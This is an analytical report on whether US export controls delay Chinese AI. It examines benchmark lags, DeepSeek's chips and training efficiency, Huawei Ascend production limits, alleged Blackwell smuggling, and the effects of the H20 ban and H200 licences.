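Analysts often have two scores and want a number of months. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so

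lag in months = 12 × (gap in points) / 14

A gap of 7 points therefore corresponds to six months. Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring American model at the time, which converts to a lag of 4.4 months. Matching K3 with older American models gives a similar result.

The conversion can also be badly wrong, because progress comes in jumps. When Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, the best American model led it by 7.6 points, which converts to 6.5 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points, or about nine months, although nothing had changed in China. Matching K2.6 with older American models gives the same lag on both days. For open-weight models in general, Epoch AI reported an average gap of 8 points in early 2026 but an average lag of only four months. The formula would convert 8 points to nearly seven months.

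The formula also needs an up-to-date growth rate. According to Epoch AI, progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024. At the earlier pace, a 7-point gap would have meant a lag of nearly a year instead of six months. When American models improve faster, each point of the gap represents less time, but the gap can also widen. If American models began to gain 20 points a year while Chinese models kept gaining 14, a 7-point gap would grow to 13 points after a year, or nearly eight months at the new pace.

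All these figures use release dates, but companies finish models before they release them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161. The first generally available model to score higher was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23. If a Chinese model reaches 161, its lag will be two months longer if measured from February instead of April. Chinese companies also wait before releasing models, so the lag should be adjusted only by the difference between the two countries' waiting times. scaling01 thinks that American companies wait longer because they do more safety testing, and that this could add about a month to the lag.

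For the same reason, how long ago American models reached a Chinese model's level doesn't predict how long catching up will take. K3 was about five months behind in July, but scaling01 projected from the trends of individual Chinese developers that one of them would match Mythos Preview in late December, nearly nine months after that model was announced.

### Why the lag is weak evidence of a delay

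Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, took V4's seven-month lag as a sign that export controls are working, and argued that closing the loopholes could extend the American lead to years. But benchmarks can't measure how far China would have trailed without the controls, so the lag is consistent with the controls having caused a long delay or no delay at all.

The trend doesn't settle the matter either. The lag has not grown since 2023, even though Washington has tightened the rules several times. That could mean that the controls do little, that Chinese developers would have caught up by now with more chips, or that they have found other ways to make up for the shortage.

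Money is one reason China might trail even without export controls. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), and they would probably still outspend their Chinese rivals if both could buy the same chips. Skilled researchers help narrow the gap, because they let a company stay close to the leaders with less compute.

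Chinese developers may also train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. This technique, called distillation, gives a model some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". The Council on Foreign Relations describes allegations involving more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, played down the role of distillation in K3's success, telling DW that the model owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

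Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking. That is plausible, because American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave fewer hacking answers to copy.

If distillation does matter, the lag depends less on chips. A developer that trains on the outputs of American models has to wait for those models to appear, so its lag partly reflects how long copying takes. More chips might shorten that time a little. They would matter much more if they let the developer stop copying and take the lead.

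Open publication also shortens China's lag without adding to its supply of chips. Chinese companies release many of their models and describe their methods, so each can build on the others' findings. Technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that open release also gets developers around the world to test and improve Chinese models. American developers can copy the published methods too, which offsets part of the effect.

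Finally, the lag measures how good a country's best model is, not how many people can use it. CAISI tested V4 Pro on its own Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, so a chip shortage at DeepSeek could not affect the score. DeepSeek said it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. High scores can also take a lot of compute to produce. Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens (word fragments) to complete the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The median for comparable models was 87 million. All else being equal, a model that generates more tokens per task needs more chips to serve the same number of users.

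## What DeepSeek achieved with restricted chips

Critics of the export controls often cite DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released V3, a model close to the best American ones, and reported training it on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. Whether V3 is evidence against the controls depends on how weak those chips were and on what DeepSeek could have built with more of them.

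### Which chips DeepSeek bought

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund in 2015, also founded and runs DeepSeek. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI policy center at CSIS, wrote in the March 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, citing the Financial Times. The A100 was then the most advanced AI chip in the world, and only four other Chinese companies had as many. The purchases were legal because the controls did not begin until that October.

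The 2022 rule blocked the A100 and its successor, the H100. But it covered a chip only if both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. Officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits, because they didn't know it could alter finished chips. Each chip contains tiny fuses for switching off faulty parts, and Nvidia blew some of them to slow the A100's links enough to sell it legally as the A800. The H800, an H100 with slower links, took only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, but it didn't ban the two chips until October 2023.

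In early 2025 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated what High-Flyer and DeepSeek owned:

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a license | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 10,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | Until April 2025 | 30,000 |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 |

If the estimate is right, five-sixths of the chips could have reached China legally. DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would reveal a breach of US law. But Allen thinks DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s alone, because the model's design suits chips with slow links.

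### What V3 cost to train

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The report gives the computing used in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), at an assumed rental price of $2 each.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
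| Final training on answers and preferences | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

On 2,048 chips, that takes 57 days. DeepSeek notes that the cost leaves out earlier research and all the experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also assumes rented chips, although DeepSeek used its own cluster. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers, almost 300 times that cost. The larger sum covers years of research and possibly the fund's trading, so it isn't the cost of V3 either. But it gives a better idea of how many chips a developer needs before a 57-day run can succeed.

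Even so, V3 took far less compute to train than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the Llama model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the better H100, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse performance. Most of the saving probably came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, divided largely among small sub-networks ("experts"), and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that V3 needs about a tenth as many operations per token as the Llama model, which uses all its parameters every time (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). A mixture of experts also saves compute on an H100, so this saving does not depend on using weaker chips.

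On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US store, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that good AI no longer required huge numbers of advanced chips, which would leave little point in denying them to China. Allen disagreed. R1 and V3 were about as good as American models from mid-2024, and training costs had been falling quickly for years. He was surprised that the advance came from a Chinese lab.

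### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

A model of V3's size has to run on many chips, which constantly exchange results. Chips in the same server exchange them over Nvidia's NVLink, and servers communicate over a slower network. The H800 matches the H100's processing power for AI work, but its NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

Developers often split each layer of a model across the chips in a server, which then have to combine their partial results at every layer. This takes too long with slow NVLink, so in training DeepSeek put different layers and different experts on different chips instead. But this sent a lot of data between servers, where each chip gets about 40 gigabytes a second in practice, compared with 160 inside a server.

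DeepSeek therefore limited where the data could go. For each token, V3 picks 8 out of 256 experts in a layer. Suppose these experts are spread evenly over eight servers. In the worst case, the chosen eight are all on different servers, and the token crosses the slow network eight times. DeepSeek requires the eight to come from at most four servers. The token then crosses the network at most four times, once per server, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips within each server. The disadvantage is that V3 can't always use the eight experts that suit a token best.

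Without further changes, sending data would still have taken about as long as the calculations, leaving the chips idle half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds two streams of work through the chips in opposite directions. While a chip calculates for one stream, it sends and receives data for the other. This takes up to 20 processor cores on each chip away from calculation to handle communication.

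These methods mostly recovered performance that the H800 had lost. They would also have been useful on H100s, because the US rules didn't slow the network between servers. DeepSeek has since dropped the four-server limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a finer schedule that runs communication and calculation at the same time, so that communication adds little time even on slower links. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

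### Whether the controls made DeepSeek efficient

DeepSeek's workarounds, which it published for others to use, fit the argument that a chip shortage forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. On this view, the controls improved China's engineering without keeping the country from the frontier of AI. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, says the controls also "supercharged" China's effort to make its own chips.

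Allen replied that every AI developer wants efficiency, with or without export controls, because compute saved on one model can go into a better one. He quoted Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who wrote that efficiency gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods and kept them secret. High-Flyer also had other reasons to hire engineers who could speed up a data center, since a few billionths of a second can determine who makes money in high-frequency trading. In January 2026, the chairman of the House China committee wrote that documents from Nvidia showed the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*).

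Allen argued, including to a House committee, that the controls should be judged by where Chinese AI would be without them. An efficient developer with many chips will do better than an equally efficient one with few. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argued that without the controls "tens of millions" of leading chips would flow into China, which would soon overtake the United States. That number is implausible, since it is more than Harithas projected the United States itself would have at the end of 2025, but Allen's argument doesn't depend on China getting that many.

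The controls could have sped DeepSeek up only if they prompted methods that saved more compute than the controls took away, and that DeepSeek would not have found otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give an idea of the loss. The network for V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek installed just over 2,000. If it would otherwise have filled the network, it had an eighth of the compute it wanted (R = 8), which is a delay of 1.3 years at fivefold yearly growth. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because DeepSeek might not have bought that many chips even without the controls. Still, workarounds for slow links are unlikely to have made up for an eightfold loss.

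V3 also provides little evidence about the rules that came later, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the 2022 rule had failed to block. Allen therefore treats its success as a delayed result of that mistake.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's statements fit Allen's account better than the argument that scarcity helped. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its latest model knew less about the world than the leading American ones and blamed "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less compute (*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025)).

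In July 2026 Liang told investors that a lack of compute limited the size of the models DeepSeek could train, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported that he put China 6 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacked compute, not talent. If Liang is right about the cause, and if the controls caused most of the shortage, they account for most of that lag. The second condition is more doubtful, because American companies are short of chips too and can outbid Chinese ones. The first is also open to doubt, because Liang was speaking to investors, who would rather hear that a company lacks chips than that it lacks talent.

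The size of DeepSeek's training runs is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what Liang tells investors. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. V4 Pro, released 16 months later, uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's largest run therefore grew about threefold, when it would have grown 8.5-fold at the frontier rate of fivefold a year. The calculation leaves out later stages of training, which may have grown faster, but it suggests that DeepSeek was falling further behind in compute even though V4 Pro was only about eight months behind in ability.

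Much richer companies report shortages too. Tencent invested 166.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. But its president, Martin Lau, told investors that both rented and self-built compute were limited and that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer, according to Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive expected the shortage to last two more years. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that both companies warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after Washington tightened its rules in November.

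### Prices and late releases

When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for the smaller Flash version and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. Pro uses less than four times as many parameters per token as Flash, so the difference in computation doesn't explain the whole price gap. A company that can't serve a model to everyone can ration it by charging a high price. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek also warned customers that V4 would have throughput problems until new Huawei chips arrived later in the year.

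A month later, though, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on Pro permanent, which cut its highest rate from 24 to 6 yuan per million tokens. According to Digital Pakistan, the company did not confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips was the reason. A company that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices, so either the shortage had eased or DeepSeek feared losing customers to competitors.

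Postponed models are more direct evidence of a delay, but a postponement can have more than one cause. According to an article republished by Citizen Power for China, US export rules and a shortage of chips slowed DeepSeek's work on R2, the planned successor to R1, but so did Beijing's push for companies to use Huawei's chips.

### The Blackwell allegation

In February 2026, two months before DeepSeek released V4, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the company had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which the United States bars from China. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical traces of them. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI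 model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The Information had already reported that DeepSeek was smuggling chips for its next model. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, Nvidia declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy criticized Washington's "expansive use of export controls" without addressing the allegation.

Technical evidence followed in November, when Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model's parameters start out as random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip generating them has. Traces of this pattern survive training. DePue found that V3's parameters match the H100's generation of chips, which includes the H800, while both versions of V4 match Blackwell. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed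 their hardware. It identifies only the chips DeepSeek used to create the starting numbers, but few developers would have a reason to switch to other chips for training.

DePue's method can't show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells in another country, and BIS did not require licenses for data centers that rent to Chinese companies until November 2026. The US government has accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of both buying Blackwell systems and renting others abroad, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). So DePue's results support the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but the claim that it had them in Inner Mongolia still depends on the unnamed official.

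If the official is right, V4 doesn't show what a Chinese company can do with permitted chips, and its lag would probably have been longer if the controls had worked. If DeepSeek rented the chips abroad, the problem was a gap in the rules rather than weak enforcement. Either way, V3 is better evidence of what DeepSeek could do with chips it could buy legally.

Former White House officials drew different policy lessons from the allegation. Chris McGuire told Reuters that the United States should not sell chips to companies that break export rules, because those companies can't be trusted to keep the chips away from the Chinese military. Saif Khan said that if DeepSeek had to rely on smuggled chips, China must be very short of its own, and licenses for the H200 would be "a lifeline".

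DePue estimates that training V4 Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. At about $70,000 each, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140 million to $175 million. A smuggler could plausibly supply that many chips, so even fairly strict enforcement might not stop a training run of this size. Serving a popular model to millions of users takes far more chips.

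## Huawei's AI chips and the limits on making them

DeepSeek is building a data center in Inner Mongolia where it plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The US can't stop that sale, because buyer and seller are both Chinese, so it can only make the chips harder to produce. How long the controls delay Chinese AI therefore depends partly on how many good chips China can make itself.

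### What Huawei sells

Huawei launched its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018, and US sanctions barred TSMC from making chips for the company in 2020, according to Caixin (2025). An Ascend consists of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) with memory beside them. The current chips differ mainly in their memory. These are the specifications, based on figures from Epoch AI:

| Chip | Processor dies | Memory | Memory speed | H100-equivalents |
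|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 2 of about 665 mm² | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 2 of about 400 mm² | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 2 of about 400 mm² | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 0.5 |

Actual performance is probably lower. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Huawei's software, CANN, is also years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascends, it never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

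### SMIC's wasted silicon

The newest Ascends have less processing power than the 910C. The likely reason is SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random across the silicon, so a large die is more likely to catch one:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which makes D about 0.0026 per mm². At that defect rate, 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's 400 mm² dies. Huawei gets far more usable silicon from each wafer by making the dies smaller, but each chip is weaker.

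SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC's process for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates an Ascend chip made by SMIC takes about eight months to go from raw wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

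Even so, SMIC could make more dies than Huawei can use. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 analysis from SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that SMIC's advanced lines would process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 80,000 in 2027. A single-digit percentage of that capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, but Huawei lacked the memory to go with them.

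### The memory bottleneck

Huawei got its foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks, mainly from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total foreign supply at 13 million.

The number of chips that a supply of memory can support is easy to calculate:

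chips = stacks ÷ stacks per chip × share of chips that survive packaging

Packaging joins dies and memory into one chip. An estimate of about 590,000 Ascend 910Cs is based on roughly 7 million memory stacks, with eight stacks per chip and 70% of chips surviving packaging. Exactly 7 million stacks would give 612,500 chips, so the estimate must use about 6.7 million, rounded up. The table shows how the estimate changes with different inputs.

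| Stacks | Survival rate | Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 70% | 612,500 |
| 7 million | 80% | 700,000 |
| 7 million | 100% | 875,000 |
| 2 million | 70% | 175,000 |
| 2 million | 100% | 250,000 |
| 13 million | 70% | 1,137,500 |

The number of memory stacks matters most because it is by far the most uncertain input. Each 910C uses eight stacks by design, and even perfect packaging would raise output by only 43%. But the supply of stacks could be anywhere from 2 million, the number Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce in 2026, to 13 million, the whole stockpile.

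Patel and colleagues concluded that 2 million stacks would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, an estimate that allows for almost no packaging losses. Other low figures are for earlier years. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. MERICS's *Despite Huawei’s progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China* put Huawei's 2024 sales at 200,000 chips, while Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 for that year.

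Sales data now suggest that the low figures were too low. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC data in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Patel and colleagues had expected output to fall in 2026 unless smuggled memory made up the difference.

Huawei avoided that fall partly by using worse memory. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million chips in 2026:

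| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these chips have the slower memory. They are suited to processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data, but less suited to writing the answer, which requires repeatedly rereading the model from memory. Another third depend on stockpiled foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Epoch AI calls its figures for smuggled memory highly speculative.

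DeepSeek's 160,000 chips are 950DTs, half of the 320,000 in the table. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, which would give the 950DT as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it offers about half as much.

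### The dies from TSMC

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is poor evidence of what China can make, because many of the dies came from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. McGuire gives a similar number and dates the production to 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo.

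The license requirement for foundries only works if the foundry knows who its real customer is, and Huawei got around it by having another company place the order.

Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million chips, or about a million after packaging losses of 30%. Those chips would equal 800,000 H100s at their rated performance, or about 600,000 at the performance DeepSeek measured. DePue thinks DeepSeek V4 was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, a tiny amount of computing power by comparison, even though each Blackwell is several times as powerful as an Ascend.

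The dies would have been useless without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Making 1.45 million 910Cs takes 11.6 million HBM stacks, most of the 13 million that China had bought abroad. Huawei could therefore build so many chips only because of two separate failures, the undetected order at TSMC and the month in which Samsung could still ship HBM. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026.

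### McGuire's comparison with Nvidia

In December 2025 McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. He multiplied each chip's performance by the number the company was likely to make. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the time, and he expected them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

McGuire also made generous assumptions about Huawei's production, putting it well above most public estimates and reaching 4 million chips in 2027, compared with about 10.1 million for Nvidia. Huawei would then make 40% as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventeenth of the performance, for roughly 2% of Nvidia's total computing power. The same method gives 5% for 2025 and 4% for 2026. In his middle scenario, the figure falls to 1% in 2027. McGuire concluded that Huawei "is falling further behind" and that this shows the controls are working.

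Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 agrees with his generous scenario. In that estimate, Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of the 23 million provided by Nvidia's 5.9 million chips.

Since then Huawei has sped up its plans. McGuire expected the next chip, the Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027, but *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that one version, the 960DT, will now arrive in the first quarter. If it doubles the 950's processing power, as Huawei promises for each generation, Rubin will be about nine times as powerful as Huawei's chip instead of 17 times. The 960DT's memory will be 2.4 times as fast as the 950's, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). But an earlier launch doesn't mean more chips, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward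 again*, notes that Huawei admitted its supply can't keep up with demand.

Huawei's gap with Nvidia is also smaller when measured by memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can answer users. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300 but less than a sixth of its processing power. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 will be 3.2% of Nvidia's by memory speed and about 1% by processing power.

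Huawei's chip production can grow even while it shrinks relative to Nvidia's. In McGuire's generous scenario, Huawei's production grows fivefold in two years. But Chinese developers need their compute to grow about fivefold every year to keep pace with the largest training runs.

### Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market

Within China, Huawei looks much stronger. IDC put Huawei's share of the market at 28% in the first half of 2026, against 34% for Nvidia. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers IDC tracks shipped more chips than a year earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95% of the market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

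The research firm Bernstein predicted that Huawei would have about 50% of the Chinese market in 2026 and Nvidia 8%, but IDC's figures make that unlikely for the year as a whole. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company concedes that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

Huawei's share of the Chinese market can grow even while the total supply of chips shrinks. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. But these counts are a poor measure of computing power, because Nvidia's H20 has less processing power than a Huawei Ascend.

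Chinese buyers want more of Huawei's AI chips than they can get. In August, Digitimes reported that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200 (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Leading Chinese developers train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones more for running them, according to The Straits Times. Huawei's progress should therefore shorten the delay in serving users before it shortens the delay in training new models.

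### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won from Nvidia. In a report to the US government, which The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia warned that Huawei's production and sales "will soar" if Nvidia is kept out of China. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so. Its report gave no timeframe and did not account for the difference in performance between the two companies' chips.

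The best evidence for the argument is what Chinese companies did once they couldn't rely on Nvidia. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. More customers also find more faults in Huawei's software, CANN, which Epoch AI thinks could help it catch up. The effect may be hard to reverse. ABC News reports that by the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips instead.

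Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before October 2022. Huawei launched the Ascend line and CANN in 2018, so it had started competing with Nvidia before the chip ban. Patel and colleagues also cite China's exclusion of Google in the 2010s as an earlier case of Beijing protecting a domestic industry.

This reply is only partly convincing. Much of the effort before 2022 came after Washington began restricting Huawei in 2019, so it may have been a reaction to those earlier controls. And if Huang's 95% figure is right, Beijing's wishes had little effect on what Chinese companies bought while Nvidia's chips were freely available.

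A stronger reply is that Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends it customers, which may well help it, but the controls on memory and equipment limit how many it can serve. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Lifting only the ban on finished chips would take away some of Huawei's customers without giving it any more memory.

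### What each side predicts after 2027

If McGuire is right, the delay should grow once the stockpiles are gone. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese memory, Huawei will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. Nvidia's output will rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million over the same period. If Chinese purchases would have grown as fast as Nvidia's output without the controls, but grow only as fast as Huawei's with them, the shortfall in new chips would be nearly four times as large in 2028 as in 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that adds about ten months to the delay. The true increase should be smaller, because Chinese developers also have existing chips, other domestic suppliers, imports and rented compute.

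Smuggling more memory would help Huawei, but not enough to catch Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese factories in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion.

If the self-sufficiency argument is right, the delay should peak and then shrink as Chinese factories expand. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic companies will meet about 86% of China's demand for AI chips by 2030. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which would require its output to grow about 3.5-fold to 4.2-fold a year from 2028. That is faster than the world's total AI compute has been growing, but slower than the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. Rhodium's two cases for 2030 also differ in whether China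 manages such an expansion.

The controls would speed up Chinese AI in the long run only if China ended up making more compute than it could have made and bought without them. Huawei's best chance of that is probably a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks processor dies vertically so that SMIC doesn't have to print smaller transistors. Huawei aims to use it to reach 1.4-nanometer chip performance by 2031 (Caixin, *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture*, 2026). Export controls don't cover many of the machines that bond the layers together, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading supplier, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

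But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030, and stacking large, hot AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to start stacking its own, denser dies in 2028.

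## The H20 ban and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, the best Nvidia chip it still allowed into China. It reversed the decision three months later, and in December it agreed to allow sales to China of a much stronger chip, the H200. These reversals are the nearest thing to an experiment on the export controls, because within weeks they changed what Chinese companies could legally buy, while the companies' engineers, budgets and electricity supply stayed much the same.

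### Three months without the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 after the October 2023 rule blocked the H800. It is a slowed-down H200 with less than a sixth of the processing power, but it kept fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which means well over a million chips.

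Buyers paid an average of about $82,000 per H100-equivalent for that compute, while actual H100s cost about $25,000 each in some of the smuggling cases Epoch AI lists. If Nvidia had had enough to spare, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s, with 3.3 times the processing power. A developer that relied entirely on H20s therefore had less than a third of the compute it could have had (R = 3.3), a delay of about nine months at fivefold yearly growth. The typical delay from this cause was probably shorter, because most developers had other chips too and the comparison ignores the H20's good memory.

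Smugglers supplied some of the compute that China lost to the ban. The Financial Times reported that they brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. The chip most in demand was the B200, one of Nvidia's banned Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion would buy about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. H20 sales, if spread evenly over about five quarters, also supplied 44,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, so by this rough measure smuggling replaced the whole legal supply of H20s during the ban.

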